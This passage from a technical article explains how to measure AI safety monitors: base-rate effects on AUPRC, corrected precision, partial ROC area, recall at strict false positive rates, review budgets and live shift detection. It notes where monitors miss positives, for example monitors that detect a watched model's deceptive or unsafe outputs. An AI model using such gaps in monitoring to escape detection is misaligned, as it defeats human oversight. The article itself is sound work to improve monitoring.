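A team that trains several versions of a monitor and keeps the one with the highest AUPRC on a balanced validation split would choose B, and a balanced test split would confirm the choice. On a balanced split with 200 cases, B's 50 highest-ranked cases include about 45 positives, close to A's 50. In live traffic with 100 positives among 10,000 cases, B's top 50 would include about five positives, while A's would still all be positives.

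B would still be better for a team that could review more than about 570 of those 10,000 cases. Such a team could therefore choose the right monitor by relying on the balanced split, but only by luck.

Brabec and colleagues plotted a similar reversal, in which two classifiers switched order by AUPRC as the base rate changed, and they found the same for the F1 score. They warn that researchers could exploit this by reporting the base rate at which their own method wins. A team can also do this without bad intent by enriching its data until the results look sensible, because that also means choosing a base rate.

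A team can check whether a change in the base rate alone could reverse the order of two monitors by plotting both ROC curves on its enriched validation split. By Davis and Goadrich's theorem, this can happen only if the curves cross, as A's and B's do. If they cross, the team has to decide which part of the curve it will use; otherwise it can trust the order, apart from random error.

### When the positives are the watched model's own failures

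Some monitors detect failures of the model they monitor, such as unsafe responses, mistaken tool calls or attempts to deceive, rather than harmful user requests. Their base rate depends on the monitored model. A less safe model produces more positives, which raises AUPRC even if the monitor is no better.

Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019) noted this problem in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, where they tested how well an image classifier's uncertainty identified the images it got wrong. The positives were therefore the classifier's errors. They compared single networks with an ensemble, which averages the predictions of 100 networks and makes fewer errors. The table covers three standard image datasets.

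| Images | Watched model | Error rate | AUPRC | Rejection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Single network | 8.0% | 0.482 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 6.2% | 0.439 | 0.868 |
| CIFAR-100 | Single network | 30.4% | 0.698 | 0.725 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ensemble | 26.3% | 0.672 | 0.750 |
| TinyImageNet | Single network | 41.8% | 0.779 | 0.708 |
| TinyImageNet | Ensemble | 36.6% | 0.765 | 0.738 |

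By AUPRC, errors seem easier to detect in the single networks on all three datasets, and easiest on TinyImageNet, where the networks make the most errors. The rejection ratio, which Malinin and colleagues prefer because it doesn't depend on the error rate, gives the opposite order in both comparisons.

The rejection ratio imagines handing predictions to a perfect human, starting with those the model is least sure of, and measures how quickly the remaining errors disappear. A score of 0 means no faster than in random order, and a score of 1 means as fast as possible. If the error rate is e, the gain over random order is e×(1−e)×(ROC area − 1/2), and the largest possible gain is e×(1−e)/2. Dividing one by the other removes e:

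rejection ratio = 2 × ROC area − 1

So the ratio is the ROC area on a different scale. On CIFAR-10, the single network's ratio of 0.846 corresponds to an ROC area of 0.923, and the ensemble's 0.868 corresponds to 0.934. The differences in the table are small, and Malinin and colleagues had only one ensemble per dataset, so the direction of the difference in any single row could be partly due to chance. This is less likely because the direction is the same on all three datasets.

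The same distortion can affect comparisons between language models. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, the share of harmful responses ranged from 1.5% to 6.2% across the seven models. A monitor with monitor B's ROC curve on both the safest and the least safe model would separate the two classes equally well in each, but its AUPRC would be 0.13 on the safest and 0.40 on the least safe. Anyone comparing these figures might conclude that the least safe model was three times as easy to monitor. Dividing AUPRC by the base rate, as *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* does before comparing language models, would give 8.8 and 6.4, wrongly suggesting that the safest model was easier to monitor.

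This mistake is most worrying when a developer tracks one model over time. If safety training halves the rate of harmful responses, the monitor's AUPRC will usually fall, and the developer may conclude that training has made the harmful responses harder to detect. That could be true, since training might remove the blatant failures and leave only subtle ones, which are harder to distinguish from negatives. But AUPRC usually falls even if the remaining failures are no subtler than before, so the developer can't tell from AUPRC alone which has happened. The ROC area falls only if the cases themselves have changed.

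### Changes in the cases themselves

In a pure base-rate shift, also called label shift, each class looks the same in both splits and only the proportions of positives and negatives differ. Recall and the false positive rate then stay the same at every threshold, so the formula accounts for the whole change in precision. Williams tested this on a simple artificial problem with 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives. The predicted precision-recall curve for a set with 500 positives closely matched the real one.

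Real splits seldom differ so neatly, because most methods of adding positives or negatives also change what they look like.

| What changes | ROC area | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Only the base rate falls | Stays the same | Falls |
| Extra negatives that all score below every positive | Rises | Stays the same |
| Harmless cases that look more like harmful ones | Falls | Falls |
| Harmful cases that are subtler or better disguised | Falls | Falls |

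The last two rows apply only if the base rate stays the same. Several of these changes usually happen at once, and AUPRC can then move in either direction.

For example, a team might search for positives by labeling only the cases that an older monitor scored highly. Every positive in the split is then one that the older monitor could already find, and the negatives are unusually difficult because they are harmless cases that it also scored highly. Positives that it ranked low never enter the split, so a new monitor gets no credit for catching them. The random picks in OpenAI's method are valuable because they are the only part that resembles ordinary traffic.

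Written positives have a different bias. Markov and colleagues generated self-harm examples by giving GPT-3 a template that specified the topic, the narrator and the type of text, such as a forum post. Texts like these may be more explicit than what real people write. Monitors trained on public data alone had an AUPRC of 0.063 for self-harm on the production validation set. Adding synthetic examples raised it only to 0.086, while also adding labeled production examples raised it to 0.621. All three figures come from the same validation set, so its base rate can't explain the difference. The public and synthetic texts were probably a poor match for what people sent to OpenAI's models.

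Differences in the kind of case can reorder methods more thoroughly than differences in base rate. *Evaluating link prediction* (I, Mathi and Sett, 2025) compared 58 methods for predicting missing or future connections in networks, such as new friendships. It tested them on pairs of people or objects two steps apart in the network and on pairs three steps apart, keeping the ratio of positives to negatives the same. In most datasets, both areas differed significantly between the two kinds of pair.

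The order of the methods changed too. When the methods were ranked by ROC area, the rank correlation between the two kinds of pair ranged from −0.18 to 0.66, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. A change in base rate alone could not reorder the methods by ROC area. The paper also criticizes the common practice of drawing negatives at random. Two random members of a large network are usually far apart, while real new connections tend to form between close neighbors, so a method can look good just by measuring distance. Similarly, a safety monitor tested on harmful prompts and random harmless ones can look good by detecting any mention of weapons or drugs.

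Live traffic usually has a lower base rate and easier negatives than a difficult test set. Suppose a monitor has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% on a balanced set whose negatives all resemble harmful requests. Its precision there is 89%. Suppose that in live traffic, 100 of 100,000 cases are positive, only 1% of the harmless cases resemble harmful requests, and the monitor never flags the other harmless cases.

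| Assumption about live traffic | True positives | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harmless cases are like those in the test set | 80 | 9,990 | 0.8% |
| Only 1% of harmless cases are like those in the test set | 80 | 100 | 44% |

A team that adjusted only for the base rate would expect fewer than one flag in 100 to be right, when almost half would be, and might abandon a useful monitor. A team can just as easily make the opposite error with a test set full of obviously harmless prompts, because live traffic then contains a larger share of difficult negatives than the test did. Abbasi and colleagues saw precision change threefold in their tests of agent monitors when they varied only the share of difficult negatives.

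The ROC area is a partial check on whether only the base rate has changed. If it differs between two splits by more than random error, the cases themselves differ, and correcting for the base rate won't be enough. If it is the same, a pure base-rate shift is plausible but not certain, because subtler positives and easier negatives can cancel out. Comparing recall and the false positive rate at several thresholds is a stricter test, since a pure base-rate shift leaves both unchanged at every threshold.

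## Correcting for the base rate and reporting at the threshold in use

If two sets of cases differ only in their base rate, a team can use a monitor's results on one to calculate its AUPRC at the other's base rate. This needs no new data and is the best correction available for an enriched test set. But it can't make up for having too few negatives in the test set, and even the corrected AUPRC doesn't show how the monitor will perform at the threshold in use.

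### Recalculating the area for a target base rate

The correction changes how much each false positive counts. Write b for the base rate of the test set and t for the target, such as the base rate of live traffic. Each negative in the test set then stands for w negatives:

w = b×(1−t) / (t×(1−b))

corrected precision = TP / (TP + w×FP)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives at a threshold. The correction doesn't change recall, so averaging the corrected precision over the positives gives the average precision at the target base rate.

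The ten-case ranking from earlier has positives at ranks 1, 3 and 6 and a base rate of 30%. For a target base rate of 1%, w is 42.4. The precisions at the three positives change from 1, 0.67 and 0.50 to 1, 0.045 and 0.023, and average precision falls from 0.722 to 0.356.

Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, compared this formula with a slower method that randomly discards test cases until the set has the desired base rate, then averages the results over many repeats. On credit card data with a fraud rate of 0.17%, the two methods gave very similar areas. Williams credits Hoiem and colleagues (2012) with the earlier idea of using one standard ratio of positives to negatives to compare how well a system detected 20 kinds of object. A safety team could do the same for different kinds of harm.

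The formula assumes that scores within each class have the same distribution in the test set and the target population. That assumption failed badly in the last section's example, where most live negatives were easier to classify than those in the test. A team can largely avoid that error by drawing its test negatives at random from live traffic, where nearly every case is harmless, but it has no equally easy way to get representative positives.

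### How many negatives the correction needs

The correction multiplies the errors in the false positive rate along with the rate itself. Suppose a test set has 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, the monitor catches 900 of the positives, and the target base rate is 0.04%. Each negative in the test set then stands for about 2,500 negatives at the target base rate.

| False positives in the test | Measured false positive rate | Corrected precision |
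|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 15% |

This test can't produce a precision between 26% and 100% at that recall, so a team that needed 50% couldn't tell whether it had reached that level.

The false positive rate that a precision of 50% requires follows from setting the true and false positives equal. With a base rate of 0.04% and a recall of 0.90,

F = 0.0004 × 0.90 / 0.9996 = 0.00036, or 0.036%

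A monitor with this false positive rate would raise no false alarms on n negatives with probability (1 − 0.00036)ⁿ. That probability drops below 5% at about 8,300 negatives, so a team needs that many, with no false alarms, to be 95% confident that the rate is low enough. If there is one false alarm, the team needs about 13,200 negatives.

Even a good monitor may fail this test. A monitor with half the permitted false positive rate would have only a 22% chance of raising no false alarms on 8,300 negatives, so the team should plan for a much larger sample.

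The corrected average precision of 0.356 in the ten-case example has the same weakness. Nearly all of it comes from the positive at rank 1, where precision stays at 1 because none of the seven negatives ranks higher. But with only seven negatives, the false positive rate at that threshold could still be 35%, which would make the precision about 1%.

### Other ways to handle the base rate

Flach and Kull, who object to taking the arithmetic mean of precisions, propose rescaling both axes of the precision-recall curve. With P for precision, R for recall and F for the false positive rate, the new axes are

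precision gain = (P − b) / ((1−b)×P) = 1 − F/R

recall gain = (R − b) / ((1−b)×R)

A monitor that flags everything has a precision gain of 0 and a recall gain of 1 at any base rate. Straight lines between points are valid on a plot of precision gain against recall gain, as they are on a ROC plot. Under a particular way of averaging over thresholds, the area under the curve determines the expected F1 score, rescaled in the same way as precision and recall.

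These are improvements, but the area still depends on the base rate through recall gain. It is also a poor choice for rare harms. Siblini and colleagues call it "hardly usable" when classes are extremely imbalanced, because both gains are close to 1 almost everywhere. At a base rate of 0.1% and a recall of 90%, cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises precision from 8% to 47%, but precision gain only from 0.989 to 0.999.

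The horizontal axis is an even bigger problem. At the same base rate, recalls between 0.1% and 1% take up 90% of it, so the area depends mostly on how a monitor performs at thresholds few operators would choose, where it catches at most one positive in a hundred.

Siblini and colleagues propose calibrated precision, which uses the formula for corrected precision but with a fixed reference base rate in place of t. The term is unrelated to calibrated probabilities. They work at a payments company and want to tell whether a fraud detector has become worse or fraud has just become rarer. In a simulation with a million cases, they lowered the base rate from 50% to 0.1% without changing either class. The ordinary AUPRC fell sharply, while the version with a fixed reference base rate hardly changed.

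The choice of reference can decide which monitor wins. Siblini and colleagues compared 30 models on each of four datasets with base rates below 1%. With a reference of 50%, calibrated precision ordered the models more like the ROC area than like the ordinary AUPRC. They recommend a reference close to the real base rate. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which studies features inside language models, applies the same correction to the F1 score:

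F1 at base rate t = 2R / (1 + R + F×(1−t)/t)

The partial ROC area does not depend on the base rate. It is the area under the ROC curve up to a maximum false positive rate, and dividing it by that maximum gives the average recall over the range. With a maximum of 1%, the crowded-top classifier described earlier scores 0.02 and the clean-top one scores 0.25, although both have a full ROC area of 0.8.

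Its weakness is that a small change in the limit can reverse a comparison. In the last section, monitor A ranked half of the positives above every negative, and monitor B mixed all the positives with the top 10% of negatives. A leads by 0.525 to 0.500 with a limit of 10%, but B leads by 0.545 to 0.528 with a limit of 11%. A team should therefore set the limit before it sees the results, based on how many false flags it can handle. If it can handle 1,000 per million messages, the limit is 0.1%.

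| Measure | What it averages | Effect of the test set's base rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUPRC at the target base rate | TP / (TP + w×FP) over recall | None, if each class stays the same | Needs many negatives and a good estimate of the target |
| Area under the precision-recall-gain curve | 1 − F/R over recall gain | Changes the horizontal axis | Depends mostly on very low recalls when harm is rare |
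| AUPRC with calibrated precision | The same as the first row, with a fixed reference for t | None, if each class stays the same | An unrealistic reference can favor the wrong monitor |
| Partial ROC area | Recall over false positive rates up to a limit | None, if each class stays the same | The limit can decide the winner |

For a monitor about to go live, AUPRC at the target base rate is the most informative of these areas. The partial ROC area is better for comparing monitors when the team knows how many false flags it can handle but not the live base rate.

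### Correcting the probabilities

A new base rate also changes what a monitor's probabilities should be. Williams writes the log odds that a case is positive as the sum of two terms. One is the log of the likelihood ratio, which depends on the case, and the other is the log of the ratio of positives to negatives, which depends only on the base rate. If only the base rate changes, the correction replaces the second term:

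new odds = old odds × [t/(1−t)] / [b/(1−b)]

Suppose a monitor gives a case a calibrated probability of 0.50 on data with a base rate of 25.53%, but live traffic has a base rate of 1.49%. The base-rate odds fall from 0.343 to 0.0151. The case's odds fall by the same factor, from 1 to 0.044, so its corrected probability is 0.04. A case would need an original probability of 0.96 to have a corrected probability of 0.50.

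These two base rates are for sexual content in OpenAI's active-learning and random samples, but applying the formula to OpenAI's data could be a mistake. The formula is correct if a team enriches its data by adding positives, or removing negatives, at random. OpenAI's active learning instead picked many cases by an earlier monitor's score. If people would judge half of all messages with a certain wording harmful, they would still judge half of those selected by score harmful. A monitor that had learned the right probability for each message would need no correction, and lowering its estimate from 0.50 to 0.04 would be a large error. A team can tell which situation applies by checking the monitor's probabilities on a random live sample.

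### Estimating the live base rate

The simplest way to find the live base rate is to label a random sample of traffic, but when harms are rare, a precise estimate requires a very large sample. If 10,000 random messages include four positives, the estimate is 0.04%, with a 95% interval of 0.016% to 0.10%. With 90% recall and a 0.036% false positive rate, precision could be from 28% to 72% over that interval.

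Labeling more of the high-scoring cases helps. Suppose a team takes a million messages, labels the 1,000 with the highest scores and finds 300 positives. It then labels 10,000 random messages from the rest and finds one positive, which represents about 100 among the rest. The total is therefore about 400, and the base rate is again 0.04%. One positive more or fewer in the random sample would change the estimate to 0.05% or 0.03%. The team still needs the random sample, because it is the only source of information about positives that the monitor misses.

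Label-shift methods estimate the base rate without any live labels. The simplest uses the share q of live cases that the monitor flags, together with its recall and false positive rate on the test set. Since q = t×R + (1−t)×F,

t = (q − F) / (R − F)

This method works well when positives are common but very badly when they are rare. Suppose the live base rate is 0.04%, recall is 90% and the false positive rate is 1%, so the monitor flags 1.036% of traffic. If the team had measured the false positive rate as 0.9%, it would estimate a base rate of 0.15%, almost four times too high. If it had measured 1.1%, the estimate would be negative. More complex methods use the whole distribution of live scores, but they also have to separate a tiny number of positives from small errors in the count of false positives.

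The odds that a flag is right are proportional to the odds of the base rate, so a wrong estimate of the base rate shifts those odds by the same factor. If a team expects a precision of 50% at a base rate of 0.04% and the true rate is 0.02%, precision will be 33%. If the true rate is 0.1%, it will be 71%. Reporting the corrected AUPRC at both ends of the base rate's interval shows this uncertainty.

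Yu and colleagues use live base rates in a related way to weight safety benchmark results. They multiply the share of harmful prompts that a model fails to refuse by how common such prompts are in real traffic. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts in one benchmark. With self-harm prompts at 0.05% of queries, this implies that about one query in 90,000 is a self-harm prompt that the model fails to refuse.

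An error in the base rate carries directly into the result of this calculation. The base rates for violence and sexual content appear to be swapped in Yu and colleagues' table, because their results match the formula only when the two are switched back. The two rates differ by a factor of 7.5.

### Recall at a strict false positive rate

These corrections don't show an operator how many positives a monitor will catch at the false positive rate the service can tolerate. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter. It tests whether language models detect unsafe text and unsupported answers better when they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The score was the probability of the verdict's token.

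For a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned to detect unsafe text, reasoning raised average accuracy from about 77% to 81% but lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate from 40.0% to 13.8%. The next table shows the results for another model, Qwen2.5 32B, without fine-tuning. All the figures are averages over nine safety tests.

| Measure | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.8% | 80.5% |
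| ROC area | 0.882 | 0.879 |
| Recall at a 15% false positive rate | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| Recall at 5% | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Recall at 3% | 44.9% | 54.4% |
| Recall at 1% | 24.1% | 36.1% |

A team choosing between the two monitors by accuracy or ROC area would see almost no difference, with a slight advantage for the one with reasoning. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor without reasoning catches 50% more positives.

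Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to overconfidence. In one example, a model gave a harmless prompt a 9% probability of being unsafe before reasoning and 99% afterward. When many false positives have scores near 1, a threshold strict enough to exclude them also excludes many true positives. Na's guard with written reasoning, described earlier, had a similar problem.

The size of the effect varies. For Llama 3 8B before fine-tuning, reasoning lowered recall at the 1% limit only from 31.8% to 29.5%. On CovidQA, a test of unsupported answers to medical questions, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall from 26.6% to 70.6%. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning raised it further, to 79.2%. But on the safety tests, averaging gave Qwen2.5 32B a recall of 33.0%, still below its result without reasoning.

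Asking a model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 was a poor substitute for using token probabilities. For QwQ-32B without reasoning, average recall at the 1% limit was 10.0% with stated confidence and 30.6% with token probabilities. On several tests, stated confidence gave a recall of zero. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to models giving few distinct values, which leaves too few thresholds to choose from.

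A 1% limit on the false positive rate is still too high for most chatbot traffic. At that limit and a base rate of 0.1%, Qwen2.5 32B would have a precision of 2.4% with reasoning and 3.5% without it. For a large service, the relevant comparison is at a false positive rate of 0.1% or below.

### What reviewers find within their budget

When people review a fixed number of cases, the most useful figure is the share of those cases that are positive. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* reports results for three review budgets. Its positives are false alarms from agent monitors, and the goal is to rank them at the top of the review queue. The main test has 510 alarms, 239 of them false. For methods that involve random training, the counts below are averages over repeated runs.

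| Method | AUPRC | False alarms in 27 reviews | In 52 reviews | In 104 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's own score | 0.534 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 50.0 |
| PULDA, an existing method | 0.592 | 17.0 | 31.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B as a model judge | 0.578 | 18.0 | 28.0 | 50.0 |
| The paper's method | 0.644 | 22.7 | 37.0 | 65.0 |

If reviewers worked in random order, they would find about 13, 24 and 49 false alarms at the three budgets. The monitor's own score therefore does no better than chance at any of them, which is hard to see from an AUPRC of 0.534 alone.

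The model judge has a lower AUPRC than PULDA but finds one more false alarm in the first 27 reviews. PULDA finds more at the two larger budgets. A difference of one case is too small to decide between them, but the reversal is a reason to measure results at the budget the team has.

The paper's method finds 22.7 false alarms in 27 reviews, a precision of 84%. The other four or so are real alarms that the method ranked among the most likely to be false. A team that dismissed the top of this list without reading it would miss unsafe agent runs, so the paper recommends using the ranking only to set the order of review.

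### Refusals and changes in live traffic

Live traffic can also differ from the data on which a team sets its threshold. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used WildChat to set thresholds for three of Anthropic's monitoring systems, aiming for a refusal rate of 0.1%. For two-stage systems, this target applied only to the second stage. On Anthropic's own traffic, the three systems refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% of queries.

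All three refused less than planned, but a different service could just as easily refuse more. At a million queries a day, the gap between 0.1% and 0.036% is 640 refusals a day. Measuring a refusal rate requires no labels, so a team can do it before launch by running the monitor on live traffic without acting on its outputs. This is how Anthropic measured the 0.05% rate mentioned earlier. These rates include correct refusals, so they give an upper limit on false refusals and no information about recall.

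A team can also watch for later changes without labels. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) compares a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones. The method raises an alarm when the largest gap between their cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic) exceeds a limit. Leong tested it with four safety classifiers on 800 simulated streams that switched from harmless prompts to altered or unfamiliar ones. In 86.8% of the streams, it raised an alarm after the switch and raised none on a matching harmless stream. With the 100-score window, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the switch.

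These changes were far larger than most base-rate shifts. The new prompts were mostly harmful, so the alarm was partly due to the base rate jumping from almost none of the prompts to almost all of them. In a further simulation, the method detected at least 80% of shifts only once about 20% of the inputs had changed. It would almost certainly miss a tenfold rise in self-harm messages from 0.04% to 0.4%.

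When Leong replaced uniform harmless traffic with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm's limit using representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. An alarm of this kind is a good reason to label a fresh sample, but it can't show whether the base rate, the kinds of cases or both have changed.

The threshold may matter more than a sophisticated alarm rule. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues raised an alarm when another model's score crossed a single threshold, which they chose with a statistical method that limits the risk of errors. This monitor was competitive with more complex ones that test a sequence of scores, on both mathematical reasoning and deliberate attempts to provoke unsafe outputs.

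### A sample report for one monitor

A hypothetical self-harm monitor gives every message a risk level from 1 to 5. Its test set has 200 positives, collected from user reports and earlier flags, and 9,800 negatives drawn at random from live traffic. The service handles 100,000 messages a day, and its target base rate is 0.1%. Each rate in the table is for a threshold that flags messages at the given level or higher.

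| Level | Positives | Negatives | Recall | False positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 2 | 50% | 0.02% | 98% | 71% |
| 4 | 40 | 8 | 70% | 0.10% | 93% | 41% |
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 85% | 1.0% | 63% | 8% |
| 2 | 20 | 900 | 95% | 10% | 16% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 10 | 8,800 | 100% | 100% | 2% | 0.1% |

Reviewers can read 200 messages a day. Flagging levels 4 and 5 would give them about 172, of which 70 would be positive. Adding level 3 would catch 15 more positives a day but raise the number of flags to about 1,100. The team therefore sets the threshold at level 4.

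It also labels 50,000 random live messages and finds 50 positives. The monitor flagged 90 of these messages, and 31 of the 90 are positive. The report could then look like this, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Base rates of the training, validation and test splits | 20%, 10% and 2% |
| Live base rate | 0.10% (0.08% to 0.13%) |
| AUPRC of a random ranking | 0.02 on the test set, 0.001 at the live base rate |
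| AUPRC on the test set | 0.79 (0.73 to 0.84), as average precision with each level as one threshold |
| AUPRC at a base rate of 0.1% | 0.45 |
| Recall at the chosen threshold | 70% on the test set (63% to 76%), 62% on live traffic (48% to 74%) |
| False positive rate at the chosen threshold | 0.10% on the test set (0.06% to 0.19%), 0.12% on live traffic |
| Precision at the chosen threshold | 41% predicted, 34% on live traffic (25% to 45%) |
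| Positives among the 90 flagged live messages | 36 predicted from the corrected probabilities, 31 found |

The AUPRC of 0.45 has no interval because the logit formula used for the 0.79 interval does not account for uncertainty about the negatives. That uncertainty is large here. If level 5 had contained no negatives instead of two, the corrected area would have been 0.61, and with five it would have been 0.33. A bootstrap that resamples both classes would give a rough interval, but collecting more negatives would help more.

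The calibration check uses probabilities corrected for the live base rate. On the test set, 98% of level 5 cases and 83% of level 4 cases are positive. Rescaling the odds lowers these probabilities to 71% and 20%. Of the flagged live messages, 36 are at level 5 and 54 are at level 4, so the expected number of positives is about 36 with the correction and 80 without it. The team found 31, which is within random error of the corrected figure.

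The live results are all slightly worse than the test results, but each difference is small enough to be chance. Recall deserves the closest attention because positives from user reports and earlier flags may be easier to detect than the rest. The monitor missed 19 live positives, which the team found only because it also labeled unflagged messages. Reading those 19 messages is the quickest way to find out whether they share a feature that the test set lacks.
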